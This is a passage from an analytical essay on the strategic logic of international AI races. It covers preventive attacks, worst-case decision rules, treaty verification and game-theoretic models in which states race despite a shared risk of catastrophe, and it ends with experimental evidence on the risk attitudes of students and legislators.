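B also needs to be fairly sure that the attack would work. A failed attack would lower B's payoff by 0.1 and leave the threat in place, so it would be worth 0.25 in the worst case. Attacking is then better than waiting only if B's lowest estimate of the chance of success is at least two in three.

A might prefer to win B's agreement by offering it a larger share. Suppose that only A could break a treaty, with a chance somewhere between 0 and 30 per cent, and that a fight is again worth 0.4 to each side. B needs 57 per cent of the prize to make up for the risk. A needs 40 per cent, because it can't count on ever breaking the treaty. These demands add up to 97 per cent, which leaves a narrow range of possible deals, all of which give A the smaller share. Both sides would have to suspect each other to rule out every deal in this example.

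### How likely analysts think an attack is

Most of the recent analyses conclude that a preventive war over AI is unlikely. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios and judged the absolute probability of war to be low. They thought a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

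Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists the four variables in the study's framework: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger of an attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, Clark notes, a state that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack.

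A government with a monopoly on AGI may be more likely to attack than others, because it would know better what a second country could do with the technology. It might also have better weapons for an attack. Rendall and colleagues suggest that other leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, but that attitude may not last. They quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a leader who believes this literally has a motive to attack preventively that a sceptic lacks.

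If Fearon is right that AGI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence, coming second would not leave a nuclear power at the winner's mercy. His chapter in the Perry World House and RAND collection gives the example of North Korea, whose economy is minuscule beside that of the United States but whose nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. America's thousands of extra warheads have not given it much power to coerce the regime. Fearon concludes that neither wonder weapons nor a shift in the balance of power is likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack.

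Fearon compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares confrontations between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more. This reduces the value of an AI lead, but a state with everything at stake might also bid very high. Fearon accepts that nuclear war becomes more likely the more intensely both sides care about what is in dispute.

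If his technical argument is right, B's highest estimate of 30 per cent in the earlier example is too high, and B should wait. But Mueller, like Patell and Guest, expects leaders to act on what they believe AGI could do, even if those beliefs are wrong. He also doubts that China's leaders would necessarily want to attack. They might let American companies reach AGI first, then copy the results and try to make better use of them, in which case sabotage would destroy the research they hoped to steal.

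Mueller worries more about small attacks than large ones. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, and a campaign large enough to cripple the industry would invite a devastating response. A cyberattack might stay secret, and an attacker that expects to stay hidden is hard to deter with threats of retaliation. A cyberattack might also take so few resources that even a poor chance of success would make it worth trying. A state that is losing the race might accept retaliation in kind, since it would be giving up a weaker AI industry to damage a stronger one. Mueller adds that small attacks probably achieve less than large ones, and that a small attack can escalate into a war.

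A crisis that began over something else could have the same result. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to raise the chance that a crisis there turns into war. Fearon similarly thinks a nuclear first strike is more likely to come from mutual fear in a crisis than from a plan.

### Planning for the worst in theory and in policy

Worst-case reasoning has a long history in the study of international politics. Realists hold that states must look after their own security because no authority stands above them. *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), by the political scientist John Mearsheimer, argues that great powers seek power largely because they can never be certain of each other's intentions. On this view, a rival's promises about AI offer little assurance, because the rival would still have its capabilities if its intentions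 changed.

Realists disagree about how far to take this. Stephen Brooks, in *Dueling Realisms* (1997), distinguished a version of realism in which states respond to the mere possibility of conflict from one in which they respond to its probability. The first is close to maxmin with a very wide set of priors. In the second, states can consider evidence that an attack is unlikely and weigh security against other goals. A state of the first kind in the example would assume that its rival would cheat, rather than estimate how likely that was as a state of the second kind would.

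A state can assume that its rival is hostile and still see no need to attack, because it can expect the rival to avoid provoking its own destruction. Mearsheimer, for example, opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He and Stephen Walt argued that the United States could deter Saddam Hussein even if he acquired nuclear weapons.

The "one percent doctrine" goes further. The phrase is the title of the journalist Ron Suskind's 2006 book about American policy after the 11 September 2001 attacks. According to Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty in deciding how to respond.

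The doctrine is much more extreme than maxmin. If B's highest estimate of the threat from A's programme were 1 per cent, a maxmin B would value waiting at 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.495, and would not attack, because attacking is worth only 0.4. A government that treated the 1 per cent as a certainty would value waiting at 0 and attack. It would be acting on a probability higher than any it thought possible, which maxmin does not allow.

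Worst-case thinking can also lead to much milder policies than attacking. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) urges officials, whatever they think of AI's prospects, to prepare for upheavals it could bring within the decade and to identify practical steps that would reduce the risks. Unlike an attack, preparing a plan does little harm if the danger never appears.

### The worst case of an attack

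The main objection to a cautious case for attack is that it applies caution to only one option. The estimate of 0.4 for a successful strike leaves out the possibility that the rival responds with nuclear weapons. A government that judges waiting by its worst case should judge attacking the same way.

Suppose a nuclear war would be worth −1 to B, as far below subjugation as subjugation is below total victory. If the chance of escalation is e, an attack that would otherwise succeed is worth 0.4(1 − e) − e. This falls below 0.35, the worst case for waiting, once e passes about 3.6 per cent. So if B's least favourable estimate of escalation is 5 per cent, a consistent maxmin government waits, even though it thinks there may be a 30 per cent chance of subjugation. If nuclear war were worth −10, B would wait even if that estimate were only half of 1 per cent.

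The one percent doctrine, which treats a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe as a certainty, gives contradictory advice here. B would have to attack if there were a 1 per cent chance of a hostile superintelligence, but would also have to refrain if there were a 1 per cent chance that the attack would start a nuclear war. The doctrine favours attack only if officials decide in advance to apply it to the superintelligence and not to the war.

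A government could reply that subjugation is as bad as nuclear war. Patell and Guest think that a rival might accept the risk of nuclear war to preserve its sovereignty. If both outcomes are worth 0, B attacks as long as its highest estimate of the chance of escalation is below 12.5 per cent. A government that compares worst cases consistently could therefore still attack, but only if it is much more confident about limiting the fight than about living with its rival. It's hard to see where that confidence would come from, because nobody could rehearse such an attack. Fearon also expects AI to make governments less sure of their own forces, because they wouldn't know whether an enemy had already got into their computer systems.

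If a government puts no limits on the dangers it imagines, maxmin doesn't help it choose between waiting and attacking, because both have the same worst case, annihilation. Fearon makes a related point about "AGI Calvinball", named after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules. If AGI might do anything that physics allows, there are endless threats and no defence against them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all such research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build AGI first would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with such power. People who cite unlimited dangers as a reason to attack only the rival's programme overlook that the same reasoning applies to their own.

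### When in doubt, keep the status quo

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a different response to ambiguity in *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986). Under his rule, two options are not comparable if the priors in the set disagree about which is better, so a decision maker keeps the status quo unless another option is better under every prior.

In the preventive attack example, even without escalation, attacking is better only if the chance of subjugation is above 20 per cent. B's estimates run from 0 to 30 per cent, so B waits, whereas under maxmin B would attack.

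The rule has an even larger effect on settlements. If the two states with a 30 per cent chance of a broken deal already have one, A will abandon it only if fighting is better even on the estimate that A would be the one to cheat. This requires 0.7x + 0.3 to be less than 0.4, so A must have less than about 14 per cent of the prize. The same limit applies to B, so any division already in force that gave A between about 14 and 86 per cent would survive. But if the two states were already fighting, the same beliefs would keep the war going, because each would sign only a deal that was better than fighting on every estimate, and each would again demand 57 per cent.

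Much therefore depends on what counts as the status quo. In Bewley's rule, it is something the decision maker can continue doing. A government at peace can continue its policy of peace, and an attack would depart from it. The government might say that an attack would defend the existing balance of power, and that the rival's AI programme is the real change. But this stretches Bewley's idea, because a government about to be overtaken cannot preserve that balance by carrying on as before.

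But current policy is also to compete. Two governments that are already developing advanced AI as fast as they can would stop only if a treaty looked better on every estimate. Bewley's rule would then discourage both attack and agreement, and the race would continue. A state might also change its default in advance by issuing standing orders to sabotage any project that crossed a certain threshold. Officials who were unsure what to do would then carry out the orders.

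Bewley's rule can be far too conservative, because a single optimistic estimate is enough to block an attack, or a treaty, that every other estimate favours. The rule is easier to defend when only one of the possible mistakes is irreversible. A government that waits can often still attack next month, but it can't undo an attack. Leaders who expect a rival's AI to improve very suddenly will deny that they can wait that long.

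### Making a settlement safer

In the original example, the two states can settle if they reduce the risk of a broken deal from 30 to 20 per cent. To achieve this, inspectors would have to catch at least one in three attempts to cheat, early enough to restore the agreed division. If each side lost only 0.02 by fighting, inspectors would have to catch about 87 per cent. For cautious states, the inspectors' minimum performance matters more than their average. If their success rate could be anything between 20 and 80 per cent, a maxmin government would assume 20 per cent. The risk of a broken deal would then be 24 per cent, which is too high for the states to settle.

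AI is hard to inspect. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the Perry World House collection, place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian systems look almost identical and inspectors would need access to algorithms and training data that reveal commercial and military secrets. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, learn little about a country's conventional forces by visiting a power station. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks. This might help to monitor weapons, but a state that wanted to break out of a settlement in secret would have a strong incentive to leave the watermark off.

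Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, sees the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives as the main source of instability and suggests that a faster, more transparent race could be safer. The condition derived above supports only part of this. A deal is easier for cautious states when they can see whether each side is keeping its promises, but knowing who would win a fight can make it harder, because uncertainty about the outcome gives them a reason to avoid fighting.

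A compensation clause would reduce what the victim of cheating stands to lose. Suppose the victim is sure to receive a share k of the prize, at the cheat's expense. Half of the prize is then worth 0.35 + 0.3k to each side in the worst case, which reaches 0.4 when k is about 17 per cent. The clause is useless if the cheat can refuse to pay, so the compensation has to be out of its reach from the start. The two sides might keep a reserve of chips in a neutral country. Fixed sums of money would be a poor substitute. Patell and Guest warn that an amount that looks very large today could seem trivial after an AI-driven boom. A secure nuclear arsenal might also limit the victim's loss, without any clause, if it guaranteed that a state would keep its territory and independence after losing the race.

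The country most likely to gain an advantage can also try to show that it wouldn't abuse that advantage. Patell and Guest call this restraint, and they think it is easier than it looks because a rival will have several doubts, which may include whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to destroy other countries. If the rival's highest estimates of these three probabilities were 80, 75 and 50 per cent, the combined risk would be 30 per cent. Lowering only the last from 50 to 33 per cent would reduce the combined risk to 20 per cent, the threshold in the example. The reassurance might not have to last for ever, since the rival may expect to catch up.

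This works only if the rival is willing to put limits on its estimates. A government that cannot rule out that hostile use of AI is certain, and plans for that case, will gain nothing from a slightly more convincing promise. To reassure such a government, the United States would have to make the hostile act difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. They also consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern AI models' behaviour. As a precedent for giving up some military advantage, they note that the United States at times during the Cold War designed its nuclear forces for stability at the expense of its ability to win a nuclear war.

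Mueller observes that a country could reassure its rival by leaving its own AI infrastructure open to attack, but that would mean protecting it less well than it could. Defences are also stabilising, because they make an attack less likely to succeed. The RAND study that Clark discusses recommends dispersed and hardened data centres with spare capacity, and Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to prioritise resilience whatever the speed of AI progress. But such data centres are harder to inspect, which is a drawback for a treaty.

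Other proposals would use the threat of attack to enforce a settlement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that allows "Protective Actions" against states trying to build superintelligence. These include narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort after diplomacy has failed, and other members would review each action for abuse. The treaty states this threat explicitly to deter even governments that wrongly see superintelligence as beneficial. If it deters them, the risk of cheating falls and more divisions become acceptable. But a member might also strike because of faulty intelligence or use a supposed violation as a pretext, and a cautious government would have to count this as another way the peace could fail.

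*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and relies on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives a reason why rivals might accept such an approach. In its game-theoretic model of the contest, dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, can create conditions for cooperation. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. A maxmin rival will act on the most alarming claim it believes, and companies looking for investors have good reasons to make alarming claims.

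## Racing despite a shared risk of catastrophe

A government that would never attack a rival's data centres might still race to build advanced AI first, even if it thought that rushing could end in disaster for everyone. Several published models predict such a race. In most of them, both states would prefer mutual restraint but race because they can't rely on it. Risk-seeking states might race even if they could sign a perfectly enforced treaty.

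### An equal split or a race

Suppose two equally advanced states can either share control of advanced AI equally and develop it safely, or race for all of it. The race has a chance d of ending in a catastrophe for both, such as losing control of the AI. Otherwise, each state is equally likely to win. If full control is worth 1, and losing and catastrophe are both worth 0, the race is worth (1 − d) × 0.5 to each state. A risk-neutral state values half of the control at 0.5, so it prefers the split whenever d is above zero.

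Two states with r = 2 value half of the control at 0.25. They prefer the race as long as the chance of catastrophe, d, is below 50 per cent. If they value a catastrophe at −1, as far below defeat as defeat is below victory, the race is worth (1 − d) × 0.5 − d. They then prefer it only if d is below one in six.

More generally, if a catastrophe is worth −k, both states prefer the race when

d < (0.5 − 2^(−r)) / (0.5 + k).

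| Taste for risk (r) | Highest d if catastrophe is worth 0 | Highest d if it is worth −1 | Highest d if it is worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | never race | never race | never race |
| 1.5 | 29% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 50% | 17% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 3.6% |

A taste for risk can therefore make a very dangerous race attractive, but only to states that don't think extinction is much worse than defeat. Even these states would prefer a safer race with the same odds of winning, so their taste for risk explains why they would race rather than share, but not why they would race recklessly.

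One such state may be enough to prevent a deal. Suppose that A has r = 2, B is risk-neutral, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If d is 10 per cent, A needs at least 67 per cent of the control to give up the race and B needs at least 45 per cent. These add up to 112 per cent, so no split satisfies both. A deal becomes possible only when d reaches about 24 per cent. Below that, B will probably race too, although it would have accepted half of the control.

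States' attitudes to unknown odds also affect whether they race. Suppose each state's chance of winning is somewhere between 30 and 70 per cent. Two risk-neutral states that go by the best case value the race at 0.7 × (1 − d), so they prefer it to half of the control while the danger is below about 29 per cent. Two states with r = 2 that use maxmin, and so go by the worst case, value the race at 0.3 × (1 − d). They prefer it only while the danger is below about 17 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when they know the odds are even. If the danger itself is uncertain, maxmin states will also go by the highest estimate of it.

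### How to tell distrust from a liking for gambles

We can find out why two states are racing by considering whether they would sign a treaty that neither could break. If both would sign, they are racing because they don't trust each other, and inspections could end the race. If at least one would refuse every division of control, it prefers the gamble, and inspections would do nothing to stop the race because that state isn't worried about cheating.

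*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If they meant it, their companies are racing because they don't trust their competitors to stop. But such answers commit them to very little, and governments might answer differently.

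The usual case for racing also relies on distrust. The 2025 paper *Against racing to AGI* lists four assumptions behind the view that the United States should race. One is that another country is already racing or is likely to start. If China had no plans to build AGI quickly, the United States would have no urgent need to do so. A state that refused to share control because it liked the gamble wouldn't need this assumption to justify racing.

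### Models in which both states would rather hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. Whoever builds AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added danger of misuse, war or loss of control. The countries have equal chances of coming first if they choose the same pace. If only one accelerates, the slower one's chance falls to x.

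Each country expects 0.5A + 0.5B if both hold back, and c less than that if both accelerate, so both prefer mutual restraint to mutual acceleration, however large the prize. But a country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of winning. If this gain is greater than c, each will accelerate whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by accelerating but both end up worse off than if both had held back. If c is greater, the countries are in a coordination game, and each will hold back as long as it expects the other to.

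Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent, a gain of 0.2. If c is 0.1, a country gets 0.6 by accelerating alone, 0.5 if both hold back, 0.4 if both accelerate and 0.2 if it holds back alone. Both accelerate, although both would sign an enforceable treaty to hold back. If c is 0.3, accelerating alone is worth only 0.4, so neither has a reason to break the treaty.

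In this model, a taste for risk doesn't affect how a country compares mutual restraint with racing, because even if both countries hold back, one still builds AGI first and the other second. Mutual restraint is therefore a gamble with the same odds and less danger. The model doesn't include a guaranteed share, which is the option a gambler would refuse.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly. In any round where AGI doesn't arrive, the countries earn only the returns from ordinary progress. If c is 0.1, each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it arrives in each round, restraint is stable as long as it returns about 0.01 more per round than accelerating alone. If that chance is 50 per cent, restraint has to return 0.1 more. Restraint is therefore harder to maintain when AGI seems close.

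The 2026 paper on a moratorium, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, uses a similar set-up. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and loss of control is worth −C to both states. W is 1 if the winner takes everything. Pausing removes the danger but slows a state down. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. The paper bases this figure partly on a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale.

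The model has four strategic worlds, depending on what each state does in response to the other. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races. In Subversion, the leading state pauses while the one behind races to catch up.

C largely determines which world the states are in. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with fairly predictable technology (σ = 0.1 in the paper's notation), the paper's formulas give Preemption when C is below about 1.6, Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony above that. Such a state will therefore pause while its rival races only if the gap in value between defeat and loss of control is almost nine times the gap between victory and defeat. Subversion is possible only when the states are unequal. If the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning when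 both choose the same policy, Subversion occurs when C is between about 1 and 3.7.

Both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race in all four worlds. A mutual race multiplies the value of a mutual pause by 0.85 and adds a 15 per cent chance of −C. If the states are evenly matched and C is 1, a mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each and a mutual race about 0.28. They race anyway because racing while the other pauses is worth 0.57, and pausing while the other races is worth only 0.06. As in the previous model, a mutual pause leaves each state's chance of winning unchanged, so even states that liked gambling would prefer it to a mutual race.

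Root's RAND study also begins with a prisoner's dilemma. The United States and China would achieve the highest economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Their attitudes to risk don't explain this result, because players in a prisoner's dilemma always prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or the chance of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repeated play can support restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime.

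*The Manhattan Trap* is more optimistic. It argues that the risks of war, loss of control and concentrated power are so great that neither state would want to build superintelligence if it knew the other wouldn't. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

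*The Manhattan Trap* and the prisoner's dilemma models differ in the value they assign to racing alone. If a lone racer could safely gain control of the world, its payoff would be much higher than 2, and it might break any treaty that its rival couldn't enforce. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a technology powerful enough to give a racer that control would also be especially dangerous to its builder.

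### Why greater danger might not slow a race

It seems natural to expect states to slow down as a race becomes more dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that they might not. It models two risk-neutral states that are each deciding whether to deploy AGI before the other. Let V be the value of the prize, π the chance that the AGI is safe, D the harm a catastrophe does to each state, I the cost of deployment and S the loser's share of the prize. The state that deploys first gets

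(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other gets

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The payoffs from leading and following include the same expected harm, (1 − π)D, so it cancels when a state compares them. A state will deploy first if the prize is worth more than I / ((1 − 2S)π), no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose that the prize is worth 20, the loser gets none of it, and the AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. Deploying lowers a state's payoff by 10, and a catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by 100. Deploying first is then worth 16 − 20 − 10 = −14, and following is worth −20. Each state would rather deploy, although both would get 0 if neither did. The paper calls this situation the suicide region. With the other values unchanged, it covers any prize worth between 12.5 and 37.5. If a catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by 200 instead, deploying is worth −34 and following −40,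 so each state still prefers to deploy, and the region extends up to 62.5.

These states don't like risk. They race, expecting −14, because they expect −20 otherwise, and the model assumes that an unbeaten rival will deploy. Greater danger doesn't deter them from racing, but it makes them more eager for an enforceable ban, which would leave each at least 14 better off in the first case and at least 34 in the second. By contrast, if two states with r = 2 learned that the chance of catastrophe was 60 per cent instead of 30, they would stop preferring the race to an equal split, at least if they thought a catastrophe no worse than defeat.

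Danger can even encourage a race if each state believes it would be more careful than its rival. Suppose each thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 60 per cent chance. Following is then worth −40 in the original example, so the advantage of deploying first rises from 6 to 26. The paper calls the extra 20 a saviour premium. But the two states can't both be right, so this race results from a disagreement about the facts, and sharing evidence about safety might help end it.

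*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) concludes instead that greater danger can discourage racing. In its model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, they might race or keep pace with safety research, and when it is high, keeping pace is the only equilibrium.

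The two models differ mainly in how the rival responds when one side holds back. In the suicide region, the rival deploys anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival sees the pause and may have its own reasons to match it, so a firm that slows down can reduce the danger. A state deciding whether to pause would therefore need to know how quickly its rival could detect the pause and respond. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

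The model's low-risk case also complicates the test for distrust. Progress by both firms raises both firms' profits, so pacing means forgoing some profit. If racing made profits grow 2.5 percentage points a year faster than pacing did, and added a risk of disaster equivalent to 2 per cent a year, both firms would do better by racing even if they trusted each other completely. Similarly, two risk-neutral states would refuse an equal split if the treaty wasted 10 per cent of the technology's benefits and the race had only a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. An analyst therefore has to check how much benefit an enforceable treaty would lose through delay before concluding from a state's refusal that it likes gambling.

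*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can stop developing a technology permanently, where the danger comes only from developing it further. When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If they can immediately see each other stop, they do so before the danger gets much too high. If they find out slowly, they may race until disaster is certain. They may also do this if each thinks its rival is quite likely to be a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh stress that even risk-neutral, patient firms can take these excessive risks.

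Better monitoring doesn't always help in that model. When trust is moderate and detection becomes somewhat faster, each firm may prefer to keep going until it has seen the other stop, so neither stops first. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. A good but not excellent inspection system could therefore make a treaty harder to start.

A laboratory experiment gives some support to explanations based on rivalry. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but its risk accumulated to as much as 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The results did not support the preregistered comparison between risk levels or a role for participants' measured risk attitudes. Early choices, the opponent's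 behaviour and fear of falling behind seemed to matter more. However, unsafe choices endangered only the player's own winnings, whereas a catastrophe in an AI race would also harm the rival.

### Whether defeat is as bad as extinction

A government will accept more danger to avoid losing if it thinks defeat is nearly as bad as a catastrophe. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which would leave the United States either at China's mercy or in a global catastrophe. If the United States considers these outcomes as bad as losing control of its own system, it will build, because 10 per cent is less than 20.

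The answer can change if extinction is worse than defeat. Suppose that China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If the United States held back, it would face a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe and an 18 per cent chance of defeat. Building would raise the chance of catastrophe by 8 percentage points and remove the chance of defeat. If the United States aims only to avoid these two outcomes, building is worthwhile only when catastrophe is less than 2.25 times as bad as defeat.

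The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. *The Manhattan Trap* doesn't expect states to take this view, but argues that they could cooperate without it.

An early model of AI races, published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016, represents this ranking with a number called enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a competitor regards a rival's victory as 40 per cent as bad as disaster. An enmity of 1 means the two are equally bad. Two states with r = 2 and an enmity of 1 prefer a race to an equal split when d is below 50 per cent. This limit falls to 17 per cent with an enmity of 0.5, and to 12.5 per cent with an enmity of 0.4. Two risk-neutral states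 prefer the split at every level of enmity, so enmity alone can't make them prefer a race.

Some analyses prioritize avoiding defeat by a rival over avoiding catastrophe because defeat seems closer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats domination by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control as a future one. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, with no term for catastrophe. But if the multiple is 1 and both states advance equally, neither gains security from the race, so adding even a small chance of catastrophe would make both prefer to stop.

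*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* assigns defeat and catastrophe the same value, 0, but notes that this is probably unrealistic. States would presumably rather be conquered by other people than destroyed by AI. The paper's model sets the value of an agreement at 1, and the paper describes it as reasonable to value victory at no more than 1.5 and to put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. If victory is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a state will break the agreement only if doing so gives it more than about a 74 per cent chance of winning.

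Correcting the assumption can move this threshold in either direction. If defeat is worth 0.5 and a catastrophe is still worth 0, the threshold falls to 61 per cent, because a state that cheats has less to fear from losing. If defeat is still worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1, the threshold rises to 81 per cent. The result depends on how defeat and catastrophe each compare with the agreement, not just on catastrophe being worse than defeat.

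A milder defeat is more reassuring in the other models. In the moratorium model, raising the value of a safe defeat from 0 to 0.3 lowers the C at which two evenly matched states can sustain a pause from about 1.6 to 0.8. One side eventually loses even after a mutual pause, so a milder defeat makes the pause more attractive too. In the example from the suicide region, giving the loser 40 per cent of the prize raises the value at which a state would deploy first from 12.5 to 62.5. *Against racing to AGI* similarly observes that losing the race would be much less frightening if AI didn't provide a decisive strategic advantage.

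The hardware paper's agreement gives each side a certain outcome, unlike the restraint in the other models, so a taste for gambling can affect whether states want it. Suppose the agreement gives each side half of the prize, and that this half is worth 1. A state that values victory at 1.5 then values half the prize at two thirds of the whole, which makes it risk-averse, with an r of about 0.58. A risk-neutral state would value victory at 2, and a state with r = 2 would value it at 4. With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, an evenly matched race is worth 0.68 to the first state, 0.9 to the second and 1.8 to the third. Only the third would turn down the agreement if both sides were sure to keep it. The paper's fairly hopeful conclusion therefore depends on states being cautious about the prize.

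More cautious states may not even be tempted to cheat. Once the chance of catastrophe is above about 5 per cent, a state with the logarithmic preferences described earlier would keep the agreement even if it were certain to win by breaking it, because it values half of the prize at about 95 per cent of the whole. Two such states could still race if each expected the other to, because a state that stayed out would probably get nothing. To prevent this, inspectors would only have to show each state that the other hadn't started.

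## What is known about the risk and ambiguity attitudes of states and leaders

Leaders' taste for risk or for unknown odds matters to a contest over AI only if it is strong enough. Suppose two states have even odds of winning, and each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by competing. There is no division both would accept only if they would give up a certain half of the prize for a 40 per cent chance of all of it. Researchers have mostly asked simpler questions than whether leaders would take such a gamble, and have put them to students, legislators and diplomats more often than to anyone who could start a war.

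### Students who could escalate a dispute

Miettinen and colleagues had 316 students at the University of Jena bargain in pairs over 200 units of money, worth €14. If the talks failed, the weaker player could give in and receive 10 units, leaving 200 to the stronger player, or could escalate. Escalation cost both players the same amount and gave the weaker one a chance of winning 80 units. A lottery decided the result for half the pairs, while in the other pairs both players received the average of what the lottery would have paid them.

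| | Cheap, 70% chance of winning | Expensive, 70% chance of winning | Cheap, 10% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker player's average payoff from escalating | 56 | 8 | 8 |
| Escalated when the result was a gamble | 89% | 73% | 64% |
| Escalated when the result was certain | 83% | 48% | 48% |
| Talks failed | 53% | 37% | 49% |

In the last two columns, escalating paid less on average than the 10 units for giving in. Someone who cared only about their own money and did not like risk would have given in, but most players escalated.

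A taste for risk can explain only part of this, because 48 per cent also escalated when they were certain to get 8 units instead of 10. They gave up about 14 cents to make the stronger player poorer. Risk accounts for the remaining difference, which was 25 percentage points when escalation was expensive and 16 when the chance of winning was low. The second figure is statistically weak. Miettinen and colleagues suggest that both results occur because people feel being behind as a loss, and each further step behind hurts less than the one before.

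Riskiness had almost no effect on whether the pairs reached a deal. Talks failed 45 per cent of the time when escalation was a gamble and 46 per cent when it was not. In the first column, the two players could expect 56 and 134 units from escalation, or 190 in total, so some deals would have paid both of them more, but over half of the talks failed. Each player had to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing what the other would accept, so many of these failures probably came from misjudged offers. Talks failed least often when escalation was most expensive, as one would expect from Fearon's model.

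A government behind in AI might similarly be more willing to attack after failed talks than its expected gains would justify. But the weaker player in the experiment could narrow the gap but not overtake the stronger one, and could lose at most €3.36.

### Legislators who choose between a certainty and a gamble

Psychologists often test attitudes to losses with a problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people each programme would save, while others read the same outcomes described as deaths.

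Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave a version of this problem to members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel. According to the paper's *Supporting Materials*, about 155 legislators and 1,557 citizens took part. Among legislators, 41 per cent chose the gamble when the options were described as gains and 80 per cent when they were described as losses. The figures for citizens were 36 and 71 per cent. The effect was clear in Belgium and Canada, but the 29 Israeli legislators were too few to show much.

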